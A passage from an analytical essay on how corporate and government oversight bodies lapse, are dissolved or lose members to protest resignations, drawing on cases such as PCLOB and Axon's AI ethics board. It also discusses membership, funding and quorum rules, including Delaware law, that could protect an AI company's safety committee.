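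Neither company published the board's membership, and the board reportedly met only once. Neither company announced its end, and the wider arrangement it belonged to faded over the following years. DeepMind's leaders tried to win more autonomy from Google and failed in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI team, Google Brain. Internal councils now do the work outsiders might have expected of the board.

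So little is public that it is hard to blame anyone in particular for this lapse. Google may have let the board fade because it was inconvenient, or the members may have seen no urgent work for a board whose main power concerned a technology that did not yet exist. Secrecy made the lapse much easier, because nobody outside knew who the members were, so reporters could not ask them when the board had last met.

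In 2024, DeepMind employees wrote to their leaders about Google's military contracts and asked for, among other things, a new body to keep the technology away from military customers. Four people told TIME that three months later Google had done none of what the employees asked.

### How a body lapses

A lapse usually begins with an ordinary departure, such as a member finishing a term or taking another job. The body continues with one vote fewer and perhaps more work for the remaining members. Members may also resign together in protest, which also shrinks the body.

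An oversight body can lapse if the person or board with the power to appoint its members leaves seats empty. The appointer doesn't have to justify the delay, because a search for the right candidate can always be extended. In a public body, the delay may have several causes, because one branch of government nominates members and another confirms them. In a company, the directors who find the body inconvenient may also be responsible for filling its seats.

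Meanwhile, meetings become less frequent. If the body has no chair, or if management arranges its meetings, there may be no member responsible for calling one. The company can also move the body's staff to other work or stop paying for outside experts. The remaining members can still vote, but they have less to vote on because nobody prepares the papers.

Finally the body loses its quorum. If *m* members are serving and the quorum is a fixed number *q*, the number of departures needed to break it is:

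*m* − *q* + 1

A five-member body with a quorum of three can still act after losing two members, but not after losing a third. If two seats are already empty, one departure is enough to stop it. That happened at the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that settles disputes between employers and unions, when President Trump dismissed one of its three remaining members in January 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) uses the case to show how much power over an agency a single dismissal can give. A committee under Delaware's corporation law would still have been able to act, because that law bases the quorum on the directors currently serving.

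An oversight body lapses more slowly when its members serve long, staggered terms. If one of five members' terms ends each year and nobody fills the vacancies, the body keeps its quorum of three until the third year. When all members serve the same single year, as on Google's council, the whole body can lapse at once.

### The Homeland Security department's AI board

The AI Safety and Security Board advised the US Department of Homeland Security on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. President Biden ordered its creation in October 2023, and the department named 22 members in April 2024. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with academics, civil rights leaders and public officials. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that set out what AI developers,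 cloud companies and infrastructure operators should each do to keep these systems safe.

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. He wrote in a memo that he was doing so to eliminate wasted resources, and he invited the outgoing members to reapply. The same day, Trump revoked the order under which Biden had created the board.

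Huffman removed every member of the AI board along with those of dozens of unrelated committees, so he probably was not acting on a specific objection to its AI work. He did not formally abolish the board, but the department does not appear to have appointed new members. Under the Homeland Security Act, the department's advisory committees expire after two years unless the secretary extends them in writing, so without an extension the board would have legally ceased to exist around April 2026.

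The loss of the board had a limited effect on oversight, because the board could only make recommendations and several of its most powerful members ran the companies whose products it discussed. The case is better evidence of how quickly a government can empty an advisory body than of how a check on AI companies can fail.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has a firmer legal basis. Congress created it in 2004 to ensure that the government's counterterrorism efforts respect privacy, and later made it an independent agency. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. The Senate confirms its members, who serve staggered six-year terms. The board examines government surveillance, including facial recognition, but does not oversee AI companies.

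In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had four members, and losing two would have broken its quorum. Trump dismissed the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, and the members Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, all chosen by Democrats. Only Beth Williams, a Republican appointee, remained. Some accounts, such as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, give the number of dismissals as three, and others give it as two because only Felten and LeBlanc sued. Franklin's time on the board was about to end anyway.

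Federal judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that their dismissals were unlawful, but the appeals court put his decision on hold. The law creating the board sets the length of a term but does not say that the president needs a reason to end it early, so the two men had to argue that Congress had implied such a limit. Their case has since become harder to make because, according to Bureaucracy Times, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended protection against removal at independent agencies. The case was still before the appeals court in November 2026, when Hannah James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the dismissed members.

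PCLOB stayed open and kept publishing after it lost its quorum. Its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirmed that the board still had no quorum in September 2025. A spokesperson said the board was producing "professional staff reports" under rules that members had adopted in October 2024 for operating without a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

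The most important of these reports, in April 2026, supported the government's powers under Section 702, a law that allows agencies to collect foreigners' messages without a warrant, including their messages with Americans. When the full board reviewed the same law in 2023, Franklin, Felten and LeBlanc wanted to require court approval for searches of the collected data for information about Americans, while Williams and another member dissented. With the majority gone, Williams was the only member left. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long campaigned for privacy, complained that the only remaining member was "a former Trump appointee" and said no one should fall for the report.

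The report could be right despite Wyden's complaint. Williams had held her Senate-confirmed seat since 2022, and the staff may have done careful work. But readers could easily mistake the report for the opinion of a bipartisan board. The October 2024 rules probably had a sensible purpose, to keep some work going during a vacancy, but they also kept the board's name in use after most of its members had gone.

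Williams has continued to represent the board abroad. PCLOB's *Events and Press* describes a meeting with Michael McGrath, the European commissioner for justice, about the board's "continuing role" in protecting Europeans' data sent to the United States. The Senate does not appear to have confirmed anyone to join her.

### How dissolution differs from lapse

| Body | What it rested on | How its work stopped | Position in late 2026 |
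|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | An announcement | Google dissolved it in April 2019 | No council of outsiders among the forums Google lists |
| Twitter's council | The company's invitation | Twitter dissolved it in December 2022 | No known successor |
| DeepMind's ethics board | An agreement with Google | Lapsed after reportedly meeting once | Internal councils only |
| Homeland Security's AI board | A presidential order | Members dismissed and order revoked in January 2025 | Apparently no new members |
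| PCLOB | An act of Congress | Lost its quorum in January 2025 | One member, with a lawsuit on appeal |

Dissolution attracts attention because somebody has to announce it, or at least tell the members. Google and Twitter both had to answer for their decisions within hours. A lapse may have no date for reporters to write about, and the company can truthfully say for years that the body still exists. This is the main reason managers who want to avoid criticism might prefer a lapse.

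Letting a body lapse is normally much slower than dissolving it, which matters if a decision is only days away. A new appointment could also restore the body before management gets what it wants. Management can avoid the delay by dismissing the members. In 2026 Trump dismissed every member of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, leaving nobody to make its decisions (Blacksberg, 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*).

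A lapsed body is legally easier to revive than a dissolved one because its powers and seats still exist, but reviving it can take years. PCLOB had already been through this twice. In late 2011, it had no members and two nominees awaiting Senate confirmation. The Federation of American Scientists observed that even confirming both would not produce a quorum, and that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board." The Senate took almost a year and a half to confirm the next chairman, by 53 votes to 45, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Confirms Chair of Privacy & Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

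The board lost its quorum again in January 2017 and waited about 21 months for a new one. Law360's *Sens. OK Privacy Board Picks Ahead Of EU Data Deal Review* reported that three confirmations in October 2018 let it resume monitoring surveillance programs. One new member, Felten, had a first term due to expire in January 2019, little more than three months later, according to Dissent (2018), in *Senate confirms PCLOB members ahead of Privacy Shield second-annual review*. The term was tied to the seat and had been running while the seat was empty, so delay can weaken a body even after someone fills the vacancy.

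A company could replace a dissolved advisory council in a week, since it needs nobody's permission, but it would have difficulty finding people willing to join. Anyone Google approached for a second council would know that the company did not defend the first one, even after Bryson had done so in public.

Pending work suffers whether a body is dissolved or lapses. PCLOB had been studying facial recognition at airports for several years when it lost its quorum and could no longer issue its report, as LeBlanc explained in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. If members can see a lapse coming, they may have time to finish. In the weeks before the 2017 lapse, the board completed a detailed report on the CIA and an assessment of a presidential order on privacy, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). A sudden dissolution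 doesn't give members that time. Huffman's memo also removed every member of a board that was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies, which stopped the investigation.

When an advisory body lapses, the company decides without its advice. If the body has a veto, the result depends on the default rule. If that rule makes releases wait, management has a strong interest in filling the seats quickly.

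### When a company has good reason to end a body

Some bodies finish their work. A panel that a company sets up to advise on one product has no purpose after the company withdraws the product. The two-year limit on Homeland Security's committees reflects a related concern, that advisory bodies tend to outlive their usefulness unless somebody has to decide whether to renew them.

A reorganization can also remove what a body was supposed to oversee. DeepMind's health business had a panel of independent reviewers who published critical annual reports. When Google took over the business in 2018, DeepMind said that a panel designed for a British company was unlikely to suit a global one. This was a fair point, but it was also a reason to design a larger panel, and Google did not design one.

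A company may dissolve a weak body to replace it with a stronger one. Google could have given this reason in 2019 if it had replaced its council with a smaller group that had clear powers and fixed terms. Personal conflict is a harder reason to judge. Members who refuse to meet with one another cannot give useful advice, and Google may have believed that its council had reached that point. But the council had never met. Bryson wrote that Google told members who the others were only in a late email, so it had not found out beforehand whether they objected to one another. Google could have postponed the April meeting and asked them whether they still wanted to go ahead.

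A company with a good reason for dissolving an oversight body can usually explain it. It can also let the members finish their current work, publish their last recommendations, and name the people who will take over the job. None of this takes much time or money when the body is advisory. Members of Twitter's advisory council had less than an hour's notice and never got to ask managers the questions they had prepared for that evening.

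## Mass resignation in protest

Axon makes the Taser and is the largest US producer of police body cameras. Nine of the twelve members of its AI ethics board resigned on June 6, 2022, four days after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones to stop school shootings. Axon paused the project at about the same time. The board disbanded soon afterwards, so the company lost its most persistent critics without dismissing any of them. Google, by contrast, closed its AI council while at least two members still wanted it to meet.

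### What Axon had promised

Axon set up the board in 2018 to advise it on AI products for the police, but the board could not approve or block them. Most of the civil rights advocates whom Axon invited declined to join, and about 40 organizations told the new board in an open letter that live face recognition on body cameras was categorically unethical. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was one of them, but by 2022 its surveillance litigation director, Jennifer Lynch, was on the board, so the board had apparently won over some of the doubters.

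Axon picked the first members of its AI ethics board. Existing members suggested later ones, and the board ratified them. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), each member could receive $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, which staffed the board and drafted its agendas. The center's director, Barry Friedman, was a member of the board and later chaired it. OpenAI's safety committee has far more formal power than Axon's board had, but no visible staff of its own.

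At its first meeting, the board adopted operating principles written as commitments from Axon. The first said that when Axon was considering a new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, it would give the board an opportunity to discuss the pros and cons. Axon also promised to consult the board before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. The principles contained no penalty for breaking these promises.

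For several years the arrangement worked fairly well. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it out. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the members with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The members had stayed on when Axon rejected their advice on other occasions.

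### The vote against a pilot

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser module that police could attach to drones and robots. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023), the report that the nine members published after resigning, describes more than a year of work on the proposal. Several members immediately ruled out crowd control and border patrol. The board decided to consider only one use, in which a drone might spare police from shooting an armed person who was too dangerous to approach. Handheld Tasers at the time had a maximum range of 25 feet.

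The members then designed the safest pilot they could. Local legislators would have to authorize the drones, and officers would have to be at the scene. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before it could be fired, and a human would decide on every shot. Axon would disable the drones of any customer that misused them. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against going ahead even on these terms.

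The four supporters pointed out that US police were shooting and killing more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority accepted that the drones could save lives, but doubted that the safeguards would work across some 18,000 police agencies, many of them with poor oversight, once a successful trial had led to wider sales.

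The evidence on Tasers themselves was mixed. At the board's request, Axon funded a review of the research. The review included a study of Chicago in which officers' overall use of force rose by 10 percent after they received Tasers, and their use of guns did not fall. Force incidents declined after Axon changed its training materials.

The majority objected mainly to the state of American policing, which Axon could not have fixed by redesigning the drone. A company can reasonably find it frustrating to be told, in effect, to wait for somebody else to reform, but the advice was still a relevant answer to the question Axon had asked.

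### From the Uvalde shooting to the resignations

On May 24, 2022, before the board had explained its vote to Axon, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later Friedman called an emergency video meeting of the members, according to *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). He had learned that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, wanted to announce drones for schools, and he "begged" Smith not to do so without consulting the board, as he later said in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

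Smith announced on June 2 that Axon would install drones in schools and other public places, and that a remote operator would use the buildings' cameras to guide them to a shooter. The company expected a working prototype in 2023 and a full product in 2024, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022). Axon disclosed in the announcement that most of the board had advised against police drones, and said it had asked the board to "re-engage" in light of the shootings.

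The board had discussed schools only briefly and had never designed safeguards for them. Many members thought the plan was impractical. Mass shooters often wear body armor, which can defeat a Taser, and a drone cannot open a classroom door. Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors. The plan also relied on constant camera surveillance, which the board had warned Axon against for years.

On Monday, June 6, nine members resigned and wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner." MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, an Associated Press report, dates the pause to the same day, but Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, dates it to Sunday. Smith's statement announcing the pause mentioned the resignations, so he already knew about them.

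The board almost certainly had 12 members. That number matches the 8–4 vote, and the nine who resigned used it consistently in the report they published seven months later. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), a press release from the day of the resignations, gives 13, and some news reports repeated that figure. The press release may have counted someone who had already left.

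### Smith's account

Smith told the Associated Press that he went public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" in the Uvalde police, who waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman. He denied exploiting the tragedy and said the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. In his statement on the pause, quoted in Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), he said he had meant the announcement to start a conversation. He called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and conceded that his company's passion for stopping mass shootings had "led us to move quickly."

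The original announcement supports this only in part. It called for a public discussion, but Smith also said that Axon "will begin formal product development," and the company gave delivery dates. Friedman replied that Axon could not have delivered anything for a couple of years even on its own best timeline, so it had no reason to rush.

Smith also regretted that the members had left before Axon "had a chance to address their technical questions." The board had indeed not yet presented its reasons, but Axon had chosen to make its announcement before hearing them, and most of them were not technical.

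The members' reading of the first operating principle, under which Axon broke its promise, is the better one. Axon could argue that the duty to consult before a launch did not yet apply because it had not launched anything. But the principle also covered technologies that Axon was only considering, and drones in schools clearly carried substantial ethical risks. Axon told the members shortly before the announcement and went ahead over their protests.

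### Provocation or disregard

A company could get rid of critical advisers by deliberately doing something it knows they cannot accept, so that they resign. It could also drive them to resign without setting out to, because it wants something enough to ignore their objections.

The evidence suggests that Axon disregarded its board rather than trying to make the members resign. Smith had proposed drones in schools in a 2019 book, so a quarrel with the board isn't needed to explain his enthusiasm. The announcement asked the members for more advice, which would have been odd if he hoped they would leave, although the request also made ignoring them look more polite. Axon did not present a new advisory council until September, so it probably did not have replacements ready. It also paused a project its chief executive cared about, which was a large sacrifice to get rid of a board it was already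 free to ignore.

Smith may not have expected nine resignations, but he knew he was overriding his advisers on the question that mattered most to them. Friedman had pleaded with him, and other members had objected strongly. Internal messages showing that executives had foreseen and welcomed the walkout would change this assessment, but none have become public.

### What happened to the drones

Smith remained interested in Taser drones after the pause. At an Axon conference in Las Vegas in January 2023, he announced partnerships with several drone companies, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. The nine former members published their report the same week. Smith's announcement helped make this possible, because their confidentiality agreements covered products in development but let them discuss whatever Axon had made public.

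In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September, a company spokesperson told The Markup that Taser drones were still at an early stage and that Axon had none for sale. In an interview two years later, Axon's president, Josh Isner, again described drones that would wait on school roofs and fly to a shooter by themselves, with the police deciding whether to use force (summarized in TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition*, 2025).

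In November 2026 Axon agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and become its exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). Police send these drones to emergencies ahead of officers. The deal makes Axon a much bigger drone business than it was in 2022, but there is no sign that it has started selling Taser-equipped drones.

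The resignations did not stop the product, but they probably delayed it. Axon has missed its 2024 target by about two years so far. The delay cannot all be attributed to the resignations, because Smith later described that date as an expression of what might be possible, and the engineering may have proved harder than he hoped. The best evidence that the resignations mattered is how quickly Smith paused the project. On June 3 he was due to promote the idea in a public question session on Reddit, and within three days he had suspended it. But the public reaction had also been hostile, and might have forced a pause even if the board had stayed.

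Other suppliers, which Axon's board could not have stopped, have since taken up the general idea. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reported in July 2026 that schools in three states would have such drones in the coming academic year.

### The new council and the return of face recognition

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* calls it independent and says it reviews "a limited number of early stage products per year." Early review is an advantage, and the old board had asked for it. The old board could not examine every product either.

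The main difference is that an Axon executive manages the new council, whereas Friedman and his staff at the university largely set the old board's agenda. The old board's members also often raised subjects that Axon had not asked about. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the new council, and Axon would not say directly whether the council was advising on the drones. The Markup also found that Axon appeared to have removed the old board's reports from its website. Axon has since offered the council's 2023 year-end report for download.

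The old board's best-known achievement did not last. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon body cameras, with about 50 officers and watch lists of some 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. The officers would not see the matches during the trial. Smith called it "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019.

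The board had called face recognition unreliable at the time and left open whether better technology might one day be acceptable, so Axon did not break a permanent promise. But the board required the technology to work equally well across races, and Axon acknowledged in 2025 that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The board also wanted an open democratic process before any police force adopted the technology. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial.

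Friedman criticized the trial, as he might have done if he had still been chair. But in 2019, he and his colleagues could question Axon's engineers about face recognition while the company was still deciding. By 2025, he was asking Axon to disclose test results that his board could once have requested in private.

### Whether to stay or leave

A member who stays after a serious breach keeps access and influence that outsiders lack. The resigning members wrote that the board had given them an "unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were planning. They could also influence a design before it became expensive to change, while outsiders usually learn about a product after the company has started selling it.

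But a company also benefits from the reputations of its advisory board members. Friedman said outside critics often attacked Axon's advisers for working with the company, and the members could defend themselves by pointing to decisions they had changed. That defense was much weaker after June 2. If the members had stayed, Axon could have told customers that its drones had an ethics board, and it would have learned that breaking its promise to consult the board had no consequences.

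Mecole Jordan-McBride resigned even though she was one of the four who had voted for the pilot, which shows that the breach mattered apart from any objection to the drones. She told The Record that the school plan seemed "fanciful" and not fully thought through. Because she supported the technology and left over how the company behaved, her resignation is harder to dismiss as an opponent's reaction to losing an argument.

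The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave or complain, and that those who care most about its quality are often the first to leave. The organization then loses the people who would have complained most effectively, and an oversight body also loses their votes.

Suppose that only opponents leave a board split 8 to 4 against a product, as Axon's was. Axon's published principles set no quorum, so suppose also that the quorum is seven of the original twelve members.

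| Opponents who leave | Against | In favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | Board advises against |
| Four | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Five | 3 | 4 | Board advises in favor |
| Six | 2 | 4 | No quorum |

Five is the worst number of resignations for the opponents, because the board can still act and now supports the product. A sixth leaves the board without a quorum, so it can't act. If the quorum depended on the number of members still serving, as it does by law for a Delaware board committee, the sixth resignation would only widen the supporters' lead. Opponents considering resignation should therefore check the quorum rule first.

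Something similar could have happened at Axon if the remaining three members had stayed. The board had included two former police chiefs, and judging by the job titles in the report by the nine who resigned, neither chief was among them. Former chiefs would then have been two of the three members of a board that Axon had created to bring in outside views of the police. The board disbanded instead, which at least prevented that public misunderstanding.

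### Why leaving together costs the company more

A single resignation is easy to attribute to private reasons, such as a new job. If each of twelve members has a one-in-ten chance of leaving for such reasons in any year, the chance that at least one leaves is about 72 percent, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from one departure. But if nine members resign on the same day and issue a joint statement, it cannot be a coincidence.

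Single departures also give the company time to fill each seat before the next one empties. On the board above, replacing three opponents with supporters would turn 8–4 against into 7–5 in favor, without anyone having to announce a change of policy. After a mass resignation, the company must recruit most of a board at once, from people who have read why the previous members left.

Coordinating a mass resignation is difficult. It was easier for Axon's board because the board was small, its members had worked together on the drone proposal for a year, and Friedman had already gathered them for an emergency meeting. Its members also had little money at stake, unlike the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023.

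That threat succeeded without any resignations, so Axon's advisers may have given up too much by leaving. They could have announced that they would resign within a week unless Smith suspended the plan and brought it to the board. He suspended it almost as soon as they left, so the ultimatum might have been enough, and they would still have been on the board when face recognition came back.

They may have had good reasons not to give Smith an ultimatum. Friedman said the work had depended on trust, and a board that must threaten to resign whenever it wants a hearing is no longer an adviser in the normal sense. Smith could also have used the week to look for new members. Still, they would have lost little by trying, because they could have resigned anyway if he refused. On the available evidence, an ultimatum looks like the better choice, though this is much easier to see now than it was that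 weekend.

### Resignations as a warning

Research on ordinary companies suggests that outsiders should pay attention when directors leave unexpectedly. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz, 2017) found that companies performed worse after a surprise departure of an independent director. They were also more likely to correct their published accounts, suffer an extreme fall in their share price and face lawsuits for securities fraud.

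The likely explanation is that directors who see trouble coming leave before it damages their reputations or adds to their workload. An earlier version of the study called this the "dark side" of outside directors, because the company loses them when it needs them most.

Most directors who leave early do not explain why. Since 2004, US securities rules have required listed companies to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement with the company. *Boardroom Brawls* (2017), by Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen, used these disclosures and found that many of the disputes concerned conflicts between managers' and shareholders' interests, and that share prices tended to fall when the disputes became public. But the data include only disclosed disputes, so they miss directors who resigned over a disagreement but cited "personal reasons".

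Directors may also be more willing to object when they have less to lose. In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2016), Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna examined listed companies in China, which must publish independent directors' dissenting opinions. Directors dissented more often shortly before leaving the board, and after the chairman who had appointed them left. A director who resigns in protest may therefore have held the objection for some time.

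A resignation can be a warning sign without proving wrongdoing. To use invented figures, suppose that 5 percent of companies have a serious hidden problem, and that a director leaves unexpectedly at 30 percent of those companies and at 10 percent of the others. An unexpected departure would then raise the chance of a hidden problem from 5 percent to about 14 percent, so most such departures would still be false alarms. Outsiders can judge a departure much better when the person gives reasons, so Jan Leike's public criticism of OpenAI when he left in 2024 was more useful to them than a quiet exit would have been.

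These studies cover directors with legal duties and a vote, so they apply only loosely to unpaid or lightly paid advisers. No disclosure rule applies when advisers leave an unlisted company. The nine advisers who resigned at Axon compensated for this by publishing their reasons, first in a page-long statement and later in a full report.

At least one investor acted on the warning. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, submitted a proposal asking Axon's shareholders to vote to end the Taser drone program. The foundation complained that Axon had not sought meaningful input from its ethics board before the announcement. Axon responded that police could have used a drone instead of a gun in 57 percent of the fatal shootings it had analyzed. The company did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

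## Rules that protect an oversight body's membership

Axon faced no penalty for breaking its promise to consult its ethics board, and membership rules would not have created one. Such rules matter once a body has a power that management might want to escape, such as a veto over releases. Each rule makes one way of neutralizing the body harder, but most leave another open.

### Terms and dismissal

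A fixed term lets a member disagree with management without risking the seat before a known date. If terms are staggered, nobody can replace the whole body at once by waiting for them to end. On a committee of five critics with five-year terms, one of which ends each year, management needs three years to build a friendly majority, even if it picks every successor. But if the committee is split 3–2 against management, the majority can shift as soon as one critic's term ends.

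Members who want another term have a reason to please whoever decides on renewals. A single long, nonrenewable term avoids this, but it also forces out experienced people. A seat can also be left empty when a term expires, unless a holdover rule keeps the member in office until a successor takes over. Delaware's corporation statute has such a rule for directors, but not for their committee seats. Holdover members have little security, because naming a successor ends their service.

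The strength of a rule that allows removal only for cause depends on the list of causes. Helen Toner's paper comparing OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic might have been cause for removal under a clause covering any harm to the company's reputation, but not under one limited to fraud, incapacity and serious breaches of confidentiality.

If the directors who want to remove a member can also decide whether there is cause, a for-cause rule does little more than make them write down a reason. An arbitrator or a court would be a better judge, but slower, and suspending the member during the proceedings could do as much harm as dismissal. The body's rules should therefore let the member keep voting until the ruling.

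### Who fills the seats, and how many there are

If an outside institution such as a university, a court or a separate trust appoints the members, management can't choose its own critics. But few people understand advanced AI well, and many of them work for AI companies or hope to. An outside appointer may therefore ask the company for names, which gives management back some of its influence. Outside appointers can also be slow or have political aims of their own.

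Letting members choose their successors keeps management and politicians out of the selection. The rule works well only if the first members are well chosen, and the company usually chooses them. A body that recruits like-minded people may also stop noticing its own mistakes. Members can also deadlock over appointments, as OpenAI's board apparently did over its three empty seats in 2023.

A minimum size with a deadline for filling seats would have dealt with that, provided that missing the deadline had a consequence. The simplest is to pass the choice to a second appointer. For example, members might have 60 days to fill a seat, after which a retired judge would choose from a list of qualified candidates. Without a second appointer, a deadline mostly gives critics a reason to complain when it is missed, and it can also push a body into accepting a weak candidate.

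A cap on added seats stops management from outvoting critics by appointing new members, which the other rules still allow. On a committee of five with three critics, two new friendly members are enough to change the majority. The cap can be a fixed number, or the rules can guarantee outside appointees a majority however large the body becomes, so that each new seat for management brings another for them. Either version fails if the people who want more seats can amend it.

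### Money

A company can weaken an oversight body without changing its membership by cutting the staff and experts who prepare its decisions. Independent funding prevents this if the company pays the money into a trust that it cannot revoke. The company can still refuse to add more, so the protection ends when the trust runs out of money.

A body that spends $30 million a year needs a permanent endowment of $750 million ($30 million ÷ 0.04) if its investments earn 4 percent after inflation. A leading AI company could afford that, but few would volunteer that much to fund a critic. A levy on several companies would spread the cost and make the body less dependent on any one of them, though all of them might prefer a body that costs little and rarely criticizes them.

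### When the committee cannot act

Suppose a safety committee has five members and a quorum of three. Three members oppose a release and two support it. Then three members leave, and the committee can no longer act.

| Members left | If releases can proceed | If releases must wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two supporters | Release on schedule | Release after one appointment |
| Two opponents | Release on schedule, over both objections | Release only after three friendly appointments |

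If releases can proceed without the committee, management benefits from the committee's collapse and has no reason to fill its empty seats. Members who side with management can also cause the collapse. If a five-member committee is split 3–2 against management and one opponent leaves, the two members who support management can deny the committee a quorum by staying away from the meeting.

If releases must wait for a quorum and the two remaining members are both supporters, a single new member restores the quorum, and the vote is at least 2–1 in favor whatever the new member thinks. The default rule then delays a release only until management finds one person. If the two remaining members are opponents, management needs three friendly appointments to win, because with one it would lose 2–1 and with two it would tie.

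A rule that delays releases protects the committee only if management does not control the appointments. If an independent party makes them, the rules could also forbid any vote on a release until all five seats are full, which would give that party time to restore the balance.

A rule that halts releases when the committee lacks a quorum can delay a security fix that a customer needs, so the rule should exempt repairs and withdrawals. A company could abuse that exemption by presenting a new model as a repair of an old one. The rule also gives each member more power when seats are empty. With three members serving and a quorum of three, any one of them can stop every release by not attending.

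If the release can go ahead once a time limit on the wait runs out, management only has to leave the seats empty until then. It would be better to let the second appointer fill the seats at the deadline.

### How far a Delaware board can bind itself

All these rules are only as durable as the document that contains them.

| Where the rule is | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Board resolution | A majority of directors at a meeting |
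| Bylaws | The stockholders, and the directors too if the charter allows |
| Contract with a stockholder | The company and that stockholder together |
| Charter | The board and the stockholders, plus any class of shares with a veto |

A board that promises by resolution to leave its safety committee alone for ten years can break that promise at its next meeting. A contract is stronger because the other party has to agree to any change. Until recently, however, it was doubtful whether a Delaware board could give up control of its own committees by contract.

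The doubt arose from a case about the investment bank Moelis & Company. Before it went public in 2014, the bank signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required his consent before the board took various actions. It also promised his nominees a proportionate share of the seats on board committees. A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued, arguing that the agreement interfered with the board's management of the company under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, according to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026).

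In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery agreed with the fund on most points. He struck down the consent rights and the promise about committees, because the statute leaves the choice of committee members to the board. He pointed out that the bank could have put most of these rights in its charter. Neff, Gerber and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* that the ruling cast doubt on thousands of similar agreements.

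Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18). The section, in effect since August 1, 2024, lets a company make such contracts with current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a), according to a summary on Mondaq. It does not validate a contract term that would be unlawful in the charter, and directors still owe the company their usual duties.

On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's decision, but only because the fund had waited almost nine years to sue. Rappaport, Lindemuth and Shapiro (2026), in *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into DExit Debate*, report that the court held the disputed terms voidable, not void. A void term never has any effect, while a voidable one stands unless somebody challenges it in time. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026)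 reports that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid or address the substance of the new statute.

A Delaware company can therefore probably promise a stockholder to keep certain people, or certain kinds of people, on a safety committee. The reversal also helps a body whose protection has gone unchallenged for years, because a late lawsuit against a voidable term may fail. But a stockholder who sues promptly could still test the new section's limits.

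The statute covers contracts with stockholders, so a university or a safety organization might have to buy a share before it could sign one. The statute is poorly suited to a nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation, which has no stockholders and whose directors can generally amend its charter by themselves. The Foundation's agreements with two attorneys general therefore matter more, although they protect its safety committee's powers better than they protect the committee's members.

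### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic built its main safeguard, a trust, into its share structure. It explains that being a public benefit corporation was not enough because that legal form makes directors accountable only to stockholders.

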